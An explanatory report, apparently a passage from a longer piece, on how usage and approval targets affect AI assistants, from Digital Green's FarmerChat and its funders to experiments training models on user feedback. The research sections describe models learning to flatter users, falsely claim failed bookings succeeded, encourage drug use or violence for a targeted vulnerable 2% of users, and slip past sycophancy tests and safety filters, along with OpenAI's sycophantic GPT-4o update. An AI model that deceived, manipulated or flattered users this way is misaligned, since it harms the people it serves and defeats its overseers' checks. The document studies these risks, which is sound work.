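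One good argument for caring about use is that an assistant with perfect answers is worthless if it fails to engage anyone. Abrol and colleagues add that low engagement often predicts a failure to improve incomes or learning. Low use of Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, shows that the problem is real. A charity that ignored usage could spend its whole grant on a service that hardly anyone wanted.

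They also distinguish use from benefit. They point out that pupils can use a tutoring app heavily without learning, and that someone can talk to a diet chatbot every day and still eat badly. So Level 3 includes a warning sign of harm and a check that measurements inside the app correspond to something outside it. At Level 4, they tell evaluators to measure real gains and avoid tests that people can game. They warn that no single metric from the lower levels reliably predicts long-term outcomes.

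These safeguards would address much of the worry about usage targets if every team reached them. A team that stops after Level 2 has a retention target and a safety check on sample answers, which it can rerun on each new version to catch inaccurate advice. But it doesn't measure whether the people it retained became worse off, for example by relying on the assistant for decisions they used to discuss with someone who knew their farm.

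### The case for delaying impact studies

Abrol and colleagues advise funders to fit their demands to a product's stage of development and avoid "premature requests for impact evaluations." They want funders to see Level 1 results first, including how often the assistant invents facts or gives unsafe answers, because an unreliable assistant is unlikely to help anyone. A randomized trial can also take years, and the charity may have replaced the version tested by the time the results arrive.

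Fuletra and You (2026), in *How AI evaluation works in practice*, interviewed organizations that build AI tools for health, justice, social protection and behavior change. Many such organizations are small or new and struggle to run a study lasting several years while still developing the product. They have to report something, so they rely on proxy metrics instead.

Some of these proxies are much easier than others to raise without helping anyone. Pinky Promise, a women's reproductive health service, tracks whether patients take their medication and whether their symptoms clear up, and an assistant can't cure an infection by being agreeable. Intelehealth, which is developing a tool for doctors who treat patients remotely, looks at diagnostic accuracy but also at consultation time, which a doctor can shorten by rushing. RightWalk Foundation, whose assistant helps people use a government apprenticeship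 portal, focused early on whether people would engage with the assistant at all, and also looks at whether they finish the paperwork more easily.

Teams also count how often people return, but Fuletra and You explain why changes in use are hard to interpret. People could stop using a tool because of a clumsy design, a weak model, unclear content or mistaken expectations. They may return more often because the last answer worked, or because it was so unclear that they had to ask again.

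Waiting to measure whether users benefit is sensible for a young product, but it is a problem if nobody sets an end date. Grants last about 18 months, so a charity could win several in a row on usage figures before anyone measures that benefit. A funder could reduce this risk with modest effort by accepting retention figures only when they come with the Level 3 warning sign of harm.

Donors are also making it easier to run experiments on usage. The Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise* describes Evidential, a platform that The Agency Fund and the research organization IDinsight developed to help nonprofits automate A/B tests with little need for a data science team. The Gates Foundation and Omidyar Network have begun to invest in evaluation services more broadly. A charity could use such a platform to compare two versions of its app by quiz scores or crop losses, but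 someone would have to collect that data separately, while the app records usage automatically.

### How FarmerChat raised its usage

Digital Green's FarmerChat shows how a charity applies the four levels in practice. The app is free to farmers, according to IFPRI (2025), a food policy research institute that is helping to test it. It answers questions about crops, livestock and pests by voice, text and image. *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, published by the Center for Global Development and written by one of its researchers and Digital Green's chief executive, reports that the app has reached about 1.6 million farmers in six countries. They have had 16 million interactions with it, about ten each on average.

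Digital Green raised sign-up completion by 21% when it removed lengthy registration requirements. Queries rose by 31% during a partnership with a telephone company that waived data charges for the app, although other things may have changed at the same time.

Both changes raised usage by removing an obstacle for farmers. Some Kenyan users had complained to interviewers that they couldn't ask the app questions without buying mobile data, so they would be unlikely to object to free access. Digital Green didn't have to neglect the accuracy of its advice to pursue a usage target here, and Holmstrom and Milgrom expect such targets to do little damage under that condition.

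A feature called visual stories is harder to judge. Farmers who engaged with the stories had longer sessions, which the center's post describes as a useful signal that could also reflect confusion. The stories also may not have caused the longer sessions, because keen users may be more likely both to open them and to stay longer.

Digital Green also redesigned the app to signal credibility and relevance to women, after interviews suggested that low trust made them cautious. Women make up 35% of its users. Trusting the app helps them only as far as its advice is reliable, and the quality is uneven. On one crop-advice benchmark, further training raised recall, the share of correct responses that the model retrieved, from 0.26 to above 0.5, with smaller gains on some crops. A farmer who trusts the app more may be less likely to check an incomplete answer with someone else.

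Grant documents and evaluation guides show that there is pressure for more users, but not that a usage target changed what FarmerChat tells farmers. Where figures are published, the gains in usage came from changes to registration and data charges. To find out whether the pressure makes an adviser more flattering, a researcher would need the versions the charity tested, the metric it used to choose between them, and a sample of answers from each version.

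### What farmers told interviewers

The best available evidence of what farmers do with the advice is the *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) by 60 Decibels, a firm that surveys the users of social programs. The firm telephoned 450 Kenyan farmers in July and August 2025, and seven in ten said they had applied FarmerChat's advice in the previous 30 days.

The firm then checked these general claims by taking each farmer's last three queries from the app's records and asking what the farmer had done as a result. Interviewers could see the queries but not FarmerChat's replies, so they couldn't prompt farmers with the right answer. Analysts later compared what each farmer reported doing with what the app had recommended.

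Of all the farmers in the survey, 66% said they had acted on a reply, and 49% described an action that matched the advice fully or partly. Only about 24% described a full match. 60 Decibels' *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations*, a shorter public summary, gives a match rate of 80%, which is also correct but excludes farmers who did not act.

Even the lower figures may be too favorable. Only 19% of the farmers the firm tried to reach took part, and people who like an app are probably more willing to spend 40 minutes talking about it. Just over half of those interviewed had a university or polytechnic education, so they weren't typical of the farmers that donors most want to help. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show what these farmers would have done without the app.

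60 Decibels warns that downloads and registered users don't reflect farmers' experience. It prefers a measure it calls meaningful use, which counts farmers who rate their willingness to recommend the app at 9 or 10 out of 10, say that it met most or all of their needs, and credit it with a much better season. Sixty-one percent of FarmerChat's users qualified, compared with a Kenyan benchmark of 27%. This measure is more informative than a download count, but all three parts depend on the farmer's opinion, so it has the same weakness as a satisfaction survey.

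A randomized trial should provide firmer evidence. Abate (2025), in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, registered a study of 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya, with 3,000 planned observations. In half the villages, farmers get help installing FarmerChat and writing questions. In half the villages of each group, farmers watch a video meant to raise their aspirations. The primary outcomes are access to and use of farm advice, knowledge and adoption of good practices, and farmers' ability to make decisions. Productivity and income are secondary. The intervention runs until December 31, 2026, and the trial until the end of March 2027. The researchers have not yet posted results.

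The trial compares having FarmerChat with not having it, so it could show that the app helps farmers, but not whether tuning it for engagement had made it less helpful.

### What FarmerChat's funders publicize

FarmerChat's funders have been describing its success without waiting for the trial. Sharma's article for the Rockefeller Foundation, *How an AI-Based App Is Bridging the Information Gap for India's Farmers*, emphasizes installs, queries and the share of farmers who report applying the advice. Andrew Sweet, a vice president of the foundation, describes the queries as one of the world's largest datasets on small farmers' concerns, and says that "these questions and the usability are the real measure of impact." He may have meant that the questions reveal what farmers need, but taken literally, his statement means that asking a question is itself the benefit, whether or not the answer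 helps.

In the same article, Nidhi Bhasin, who heads Digital Green in India, says the work won't succeed without scale, but that trust would be hard to rebuild if the charity broke it even once. Glaeser and Shleifer expect this kind of concern for reputation to restrain a nonprofit.

GitLab Foundation's *Empowering Kenyan Farmers* shows how a count of people can become a claim about income. The foundation gave $350,000 in 2023, and Digital Green used the grant to expand FarmerChat in Kenya from 200 users to several thousand. By the end of that year, 14,000 users had asked 260,000 questions. The foundation now credits the project with raising the incomes of 155,505 people by $161 a year each, which it values at $1,519 over a lifetime. It multiplies these to get a total of $236 million and reports a return of 549 times its investment. (Dividing the total by the grant gives about 675, so the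 foundation presumably made some further adjustment.)

Under this method, each additional person the foundation counts as a beneficiary adds $1,519 to the result. The estimate also compares the entire gain with one grant, although FarmerChat has had several funders. The foundation published the estimate before any randomized trial of the app had reported results. The assumed gain warrants caution because relatively few digital farm-advice services have both grown large and demonstrated real value, according to the Devex opinion article *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*. Text-message advice in India and video advice in Burkina Faso had limited effects.

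Some funding explicitly aims to increase engagement. The Agency Fund says the FarmerChat features that Digital Green will develop in its accelerator program are meant to improve the relevance and accuracy of answers and "increase user engagement and satisfaction." Digital Green's wider goals are to reach 5 million farmers and raise participants' incomes by 30% by 2028. This wording lists engagement alongside accuracy and makes both secondary to improving farmers' lives. It leaves open what the team should do if a change increases engagement but makes the answers worse.

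The Gates Foundation's *Digital Green Trust* (2026) records an August grant of $1.95 million to improve the incomes and resilience of small farmers in India through "scalable" digital advice and other services. It lists no target for users. The grant runs for 35 months, long enough to measure several harvests, but the short statement of purpose doesn't specify which figures Digital Green must report in the meantime.

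Funders and governments can also respond to better evidence. Before FarmerChat, Digital Green used videos to teach farming practices. According to J-PAL's *Video-based support for small-scale farmers around the world*, a randomized evaluation in the Indian state of Bihar convinced Digital Green's government partners that the videos were cost-effective, and one of them, Jeevika, expanded the program to 3,000 more villages. The evaluation also led Digital Green to make farmers' agency and self-confidence a central aim of its work.

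## Experiments that train models on approval instead of money

Funders' interest in satisfied, returning users harms people only if pursuing satisfaction changes how an assistant treats them. Several research teams have tested whether it does by rewarding language models for approval and examining what the models learned. Most of these experiments involve no revenue, so revenue can't have caused any harm that appears in them.

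### Teaching a model to earn thumbs up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. It talked with simulated users, played by the same kind of model or, in one setting, by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The researchers labeled the conversations users liked most as thumbs up and those they liked least as thumbs down, then trained the model to produce more of the thumbs-up kind and fewer of the thumbs-down kind. They repeated this with fresh conversations until satisfaction stopped rising. The method needs only single answers marked good or bad, which is what real apps collect.

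The experiments covered four settings. In the therapy setting, users described a temptation such as drug use, theft or violence, and liked answers that supported it. The model stopped mentioning the consequences and began to encourage the behavior, sometimes with advice on how to do it.

In the booking setting, a user asked for something like a plane ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if it had never tried to book.

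In the third setting, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risk. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, because the harmful choice turns out well for everyone who makes it.

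In the political setting, the model inferred users' opinions from their questions. Before training it already tended to agree with users, and afterward it endorsed even extreme views.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although nobody instructed the model to behave that way and the original model's answers were mostly harmless. The training method only generates random variations of the model's own answers and reinforces the ones users like.

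The booking result matters most for free assistants because it doesn't require a gullible user. Suppose a government chatbot tells someone that it has submitted a benefits form when the submission failed. Hiding the error would gain the provider a satisfied user, because a sensible person would give that answer a thumbs up and discover the problem weeks later.

### How the model singled out vulnerable users

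At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. That is implausible for therapy, where many people would value a hard truth, so Williams and colleagues split the users into two groups. The background notes for one group implied that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while those for the other described someone independent, who gave sensible feedback.

The model learned to distinguish vulnerable users from others. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, it encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as that share shrank, and it persisted in a version that didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

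A provider could easily miss this. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the difference disappeared when 2% of users were vulnerable. An auditor posing as an ordinary user would probably see nothing unusual in the answers.

The researchers also had one trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, even in cases the researchers had designed to make that difficult. This is weak evidence of intent, because written reasoning may not reflect what actually produces an answer. But it means a reviewer can't rely on the model to flag the problem.

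A follow-up suggests that an assistant that can't identify vulnerable users may flatter everybody. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (November 2026) trained a model for empathetic conversation with simulated users, some of whom wanted validation, and measured how often it sided with users who were at fault. When users stated what they wanted, the model endorsed the validation seekers more and the others less. When users hid what they wanted, it endorsed everyone more. When no users sought validation, its behavior didn't change.

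If this result carries over to real services, a charity that protects privacy by keeping no user profiles could end up applying the preferences of its neediest users to everyone else. The experiment used only one family of user simulators and one kind of conversation, but providers can check whose ratings they are training on.

### Why safety data and filters only partly worked

Williams and colleagues tried two obvious remedies. The first was to mix examples of safe behavior into each round of training. The harmful behavior persisted even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. The examples did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a provider that used them might wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

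The other remedy was to filter the training data. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and removed it if the assistant had behaved harmfully, even if the user had liked the answer. The researchers tried four versions, including one that trained the assistant to avoid the rejected answers. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy and politics, it caught most obvious cases, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline conversations that got through. In booking and risky advice, the filter often failed to detect the harm. It stopped the booking assistant from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the assistant then learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to catch.

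*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) adapted three of the four settings and found that safety training can reduce or increase the harm, depending on how researchers design the environment. A charity that further trains a model on its own users' ratings therefore can't assume that the developer's safety training will keep the model safe. It has to test the model again with conversations from its own service.

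### When preference training increases flattery

Training on approval doesn't have to produce sycophancy, because raters could reward honesty as easily as flattery. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the condition under which it does. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of preference training. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user has revealed.

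In their idealized account, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(*βr*) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here *r* is the score the reward model gives the answer, and *β* is how hard training pushes toward high scores. In the simplest case, all answers that agree with the user have one score and all answers that correct the user have another. Then

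odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(*β* × (*r*_agree − *r*_correct)).

Sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher, and falls if correcting answers do.

Suppose that, before training, a model agrees 20% of the time with the trader who believes that three good months prove his skill. If raters choose the agreeing answer in 73% of comparisons, a standard reward model scores it one point higher than the disagreeing one. The table shows the results for different raters and amounts of pressure. The numbers are illustrative.

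| Raters who prefer the agreeing answer | Pressure, *β* | Agreement before training | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 73% | 2 | 20% | 65% |
| 55% | 1 | 20% | 23% |
| 55% | 5 | 20% | 41% |
| 27% | 1 | 20% | 8% |

If the provider trains hard enough, raters who only slightly prefer answers that agree with them can damage the assistant's honesty as much as raters who strongly prefer such answers. Raters who prefer to be corrected make the assistant more honest.

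When scores vary within each group, training raises agreement exactly when the average of e^(*βr*) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. This can happen even if agreeing answers have a lower average score. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 5. Agreeing answers average only 0.5. With *β* at 0.1, training lowers agreement slightly, from 20% to 19%. With *β* at 1, it raises agreement to 59%, because the model learns to produce the charming answer. A provider that tested only light training could miss this increase and conclude that its ratings were safe.

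The starting model matters too. If it almost never agrees with a particular falsehood, training has little to amplify.

A similar effect occurs when a provider generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, as Meta's researchers did with four candidates in their experiment on predicted hearts. A model that agrees 20% of the time will produce at least one agreeing answer among four in 59% of cases. If the reward model ranks agreeing answers first, even by a small margin, an agreeing answer will be selected in all of those cases.

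Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or a user's objection to a first answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As the theory predicts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. Preference training therefore pushed toward accuracy on most of the questions, but it leaves users worse off when they ask one where agreement scores higher.

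They also propose a remedy: subtracting a penalty from the score of agreeing answers when the user is wrong. In the simple case the penalty equals the gap in scores, so it would be one point in the first two rows of the table. They prove that this prevents sycophancy from rising while changing the outcome of training as little as possible. But the penalty requires software that reliably detects agreement with a false belief, and a model in training may learn to exploit that software's mistakes. They haven't tested the penalty themselves.

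The formula includes neither price nor revenue, which supports the view that flattery starts with the reward. A provider's finances could still affect how hard it trains the model, whose ratings it uses and whether it includes a penalty.

### Whether people really prefer validation

The mechanism depends on what people reward, and the most direct evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026), which first tested 11 widely used models on questions about personal conduct. The models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. On questions from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, the models sided with that person in 51% of cases.

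The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being someone in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot validated half of them and opposed the rest.

After the live chat, participants whose chatbot had validated them rated themselves 25% more in the right than other participants did, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI didn't weaken its influence on their judgment, and neither did making its tone more neutral.

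Participants, none of whom were paying for the chatbot, nevertheless preferred the validating version. In the live chat and the imagined disputes, they rated validating replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to return with similar questions. Someone in this position would give a thumbs up to advice that had just made them less likely to apologize to a friend.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effects because it had no neutral chatbot. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they told one version of the chatbot in the live chat to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect dislike of a chatbot that condemned people whatever they had done. Participants also reported only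 whether they would return, so actual return rates could differ.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on ratings from a study of 1,500 people in 75 countries, who had judged answers in their own conversations. Two years later, 530 of those people came back and compared the retrained models with the original without knowing which was which. They preferred the retrained ones, which were also more sycophantic, wordier and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. Adapting a model to each person's ratings worked only slightly better than pooling everyone's.

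This result is milder than that of the simulated therapy sessions, since nobody found the models encouraging violence or theft. But it came from real preferences, collected without any intention of producing flattery.

Existing collections of human ratings give more mixed results. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three of them. In the collection with the strongest preference for agreement, the answer raters chose was more agreeable than the one they rejected 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. In the collection with the weakest preference, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference appeared where the user was right. The researchers, who work at Meta, conclude that the data don't support the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

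However, when users made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers to their own questions, favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. Raters in Community Alignment, a project that recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, favored the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. The two groups saw different conversations, so the question raters were asked may not explain all of the gap.

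To help explain this, Shapira and colleagues suggest that bias may be strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, since people who hold a mistaken belief are likely to prefer answers that agree with it. If so, training on users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is riskier than paying outsiders to judge the same conversations. A small charity is more likely to use its users' ratings because they are free.

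Users also give ratings too early to capture later outcomes such as regret or progress toward a goal. In *Position* (2026), Anderson, Kumar and colleagues propose that providers offer an optional mode trained and judged on those outcomes.

### Flattery when no user gives feedback

A provider could try to avoid the problem by ignoring users' reactions and having another model grade the answers. This costs much less than human raters, and a charity might expect the grading model to be neutral. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether such a judge can introduce flattery on its own.

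They began with 3,602 values that researchers had identified in real conversations with an AI system, and used an automated search to pick 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers. These included supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, to write grading instructions for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. Under these instructions, the judge was to reward answers that "validate their views" for supportiveness, and answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong" for social harmony.

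The team then trained copies of a small Llama model for 1,000 steps. For each value, one copy had a judge that emphasized it and another had a judge that emphasized its opposite. An independent grader checked how often each copy agreed with a user when it should have corrected or challenged them.

Copies with a judge that emphasized the value did so 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 37.9% for copies with a neutral judge and 36.9% for copies trained on the opposite. The rate was higher for copies trained on the value than for copies trained on its opposite for all 20 values, and the gap widened as training continued. It was largest for supportiveness, at about six percentage points.

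The changes are small, and the researchers had searched for values that would produce them. When they chose 20 values at random, the effects went in both directions. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often automated judges cause flattery, but it shows how a well-meaning organization could cause it by accident. A wellness charity would probably put support and empathy near the top of its values. To prevent this, someone would have to notice that the grading instructions rewarded agreement instead.

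Personal information can increase agreement even without training. The same team gave 14 models a paragraph about the user just before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by seven percentage points on average when the paragraph matched the user, but barely changed when it described someone else. A charity that stores short profiles so its tutor can greet pupils by name and remember their interests may therefore make the tutor less likely to correct them.

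### Sales, votes and approval compared

Few experiments allow any comparison between a commercial goal and an unpaid one, and *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes closest. El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. In each task, a model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people with different backgrounds chose between them. The model was then trained on the message the majority chose. In a second version, it also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each message.

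The table gives the share of messages in which an automated checker found a problem, before training and after the second version.

| Goal | Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | False claims about the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Votes | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Votes | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media approval | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
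| Social media approval | Encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

The models had instructions to stick to the facts, but problems became more common in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and problem. One sales pitch said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In another case, a social media post changed the reported death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

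On average, training models for unpaid goals did at least as much damage as training them for sales. The largest relative increase was 189%, in Qwen's disinformation when it competed for approval on social media. But Llama's disinformation fell in the same task, so the result depends heavily on the model. Most rates also remained low, and populist rhetoric isn't necessarily false or harmful.

These results don't show that money matters less than approval. The three tasks used different texts and counted different problems. Qwen also hardly improved at selling, so training may have put little pressure on its honesty in that task. More fundamentally, no money changed hands in any of the tasks. The "customers" picked the message they liked better, as the "voters" did, so the reward for sales was also a form of approval.

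A training procedure receives only a choice or a score, so it works the same whether the score stands for a purchase or a compliment. The experiment can't reproduce a company's decision to train harder when it sees its revenue rising, or a charity's decision to stop when it notices false claims.

### How well the results carry over to real services

Simulated users are the most obvious weakness of these experiments. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that they are easier to satisfy than real people and give much more positive feedback. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their 530 participants, it ranked the models in roughly the same overall order as the participants had, but it predicted individual judgments poorly and raised different topics.

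Relying on simulated users weakens some findings more than others. A general preference for validation also shows up in studies of real people, so that finding doesn't depend on simulation. The finding that a model singles out a vulnerable 2% of users depends on how particular individuals react, which simulators reproduce badly. No one has confirmed it with real users, and deliberately trying to would be hard to justify ethically.

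Williams and colleagues reply that their results matter if even a small minority of people behave like their simulated users. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and programming questions. El and Zou checked one of their results with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the pitches were more persuasive, but the people weren't judging whether the pitches were true.

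Another objection is that the models in these experiments are small by current standards. Williams and colleagues found similar effects in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, about three times as many as their main model. Larger models might resist such training better, or they might be better at working out which users to flatter.

The test with personal profiles shows roughly how much models differ. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a matching profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, but by only 0.3 percentage points in Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. Developers can therefore reduce flattery, but users of a free service may not benefit if it runs on the cheapest model available, as GPT-4o Mini was designed to be.

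Critics can also object that the experimenters built the outcome into the design, since a model that earns approval for encouraging drug use will learn to encourage it. This objection is fair for the therapy setting and even fairer for risky advice. It is less fair for booking, where users couldn't see the error, as people often can't when software acts for them. Real ratings also have flaws. According to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Meta's engineers decided that predictions of thumbs up were too easy to game to train on directly.

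These experiments reward models for approval in conversations of one or two exchanges, but funders ask about retention. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to produce more harm than the short conversations had. None of these studies trained a model to bring people back the next day or month. Cheng and colleagues' participants said they would return to the chatbot that validated them, which suggests that training for retention would push models in the same direction as training for approval, but this is a guess.

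Even with these reservations, the experiments show that a model can learn to flatter people, hide its failures and encourage bad decisions without any payment, when its only reward is approval from a person or another model. A charity that trains a model on ratings takes on that risk however it is funded.

These experiments can't establish how common such behavior is in free services, because the researchers chose the conditions that determine it. The 2% figure, for instance, is a simulation setting, not an estimate of how many people are vulnerable. Estimating how common the behavior is would require records of which services train on user reactions, how much weight they give those reactions and how their answers changed as a result.

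## What operators report about training on user reactions and public rankings

Two companies have published accounts of how users' reactions changed their models. OpenAI explained why a ChatGPT update began flattering people, and Meta described how it tuned chat characters for engagement over 15 versions. Disputes about Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on models' answers, show what developers do to rank higher. The OpenAI and Meta accounts can show how free users' reactions shape a model, but since both companies expect their users to bring in money, not what a provider without commercial aims would have done with the same reactions.

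### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model's responses flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day, a process that took about a day.

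OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to the longer account, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as another signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

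An illustrative calculation shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer three points higher. If the thumbs signal gets a share *w* of the total weight, the honest answer's overall lead is

(1 − *w*) × 1 − *w* × 3 = 1 − 4*w*.

The honest answer loses once *w* exceeds a quarter, even though the primary signal still favors it. OpenAI does not give the real weights in either account.

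The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. In the example, three changes that each had the effect of raising *w* by 0.1 would pass when tested separately but fail when combined. OpenAI had also seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. This is consistent with the experiment in which a short user profile made models more likely to agree.

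This explanation is the company's own judgment, and the company didn't publish a test of the same update without the thumbs data. It is also more comfortable for a company to blame a reward signal than its own wish to grow. But the explanation is specific, includes an admission that managers made a bad decision, and fits what researchers found when they trained models on simulated approval.

### Why the checks favored release

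The update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of skills such as math, coding and chat. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mainly with malicious users, and no release test tracked sycophancy. Staff who specialize in model behavior also talked to the model. Some thought it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. A small number of users tried the update in an A/B test and seemed to like it.

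Users liked the update, but testers had doubts about it. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called that "the wrong call." The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up data, so good ratings couldn't show whether the model had become more useful or more flattering. A charity that chooses between versions by retention could make a similar mistake, and it might have no specialist testers to raise doubts.

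OpenAI recognized the problem after monitoring early usage and feedback for two days, and thanked the people who had spoken up. Public complaints worked as a check because the flattery was obvious to many people. If the model had flattered only a vulnerable 2% of users, as a model did in the simulated-feedback experiments, most users would have seen nothing to complain about. A small charity might also hear too little from its users to notice a change in tone.

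OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates early. But it didn't propose to stop using user feedback, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

One of the operator's first plans was to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction" when it collects feedback. This should help with advice that people regret within a few weeks, but less with harm that takes longer to appear. Long-term satisfaction may also be hard to separate from retention, which a subscription provider has a financial reason to want.

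### How ChatGPT's free tier makes money now

Since that update, OpenAI has started selling ads as well as subscriptions, which gives it another reason to want people to return. It was showing ads in more than 40 countries by the end of August 2026, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) put the figure at 89 in October. OpenAI describes advertising as one pillar of its business, alongside consumer subscriptions, services for companies and fees from developers who use its models.

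Among other large free services, Claude carries no ads, while Meta puts its assistant and characters inside apps that advertising pays for.

OpenAI has described how it keeps ads apart from answers. A language model interprets what the user wants from several turns of conversation, and the system runs an auction among advertisers (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). According to EconoTimes, this process runs separately from the one that writes the reply, so a failure in the ad system doesn't delay the answer.

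This separation makes it harder for an advertiser to influence a particular answer, but it doesn't determine how OpenAI trains the model. A manager comparing two versions of ChatGPT can see which one people return to, and can work out that more visits mean more chances to show ads. Revenue could therefore influence which version the manager chooses, even if the ad system sends nothing to the model.

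The way advertisers pay affects which behavior is profitable. OpenAI reports that most campaigns now use bids for clicks or for outcomes such as sales. Ten short chats about products may therefore earn more than one long chat about loneliness, in which case OpenAI would gain more from return visits and shopping questions than from long sessions. The company says its measures of trust and experience have stayed strong as ads expanded, but its August notice gives no figures. It also plans to explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT, which could make it harder to keep ads separate from answers.

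### How Meta tuned its characters for engagement

OpenAI says its model became flattering by accident, whereas Meta's engineers set out to raise engagement. Their model plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and is meant more for entertainment and social contact than for factual help. *CharacterFlywheel* covers seven versions that Meta developed before the public launch in July 2024 and eight that it released afterward, up to April 2025.

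Each version went through the same cycle. Meta collected conversations. Trained annotators chose the more engaging of two possible answers, and engineers used these choices to train a reward model, which guided the characters' next round of training. Finally, the engineers compared the new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test, usually giving each to 10% of users.

The tests used two measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in which a person used the characters. If the periods are days, someone who chats on three days of the week scores 3/7. Engagement depth is the total amount of use per person, counting only people who used the characters at all. Meta doesn't disclose whether this total consists of messages, minutes or something else. For both measures, the engineers calculated

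lift = 100 × (average in the test group / average in the control group − 1).

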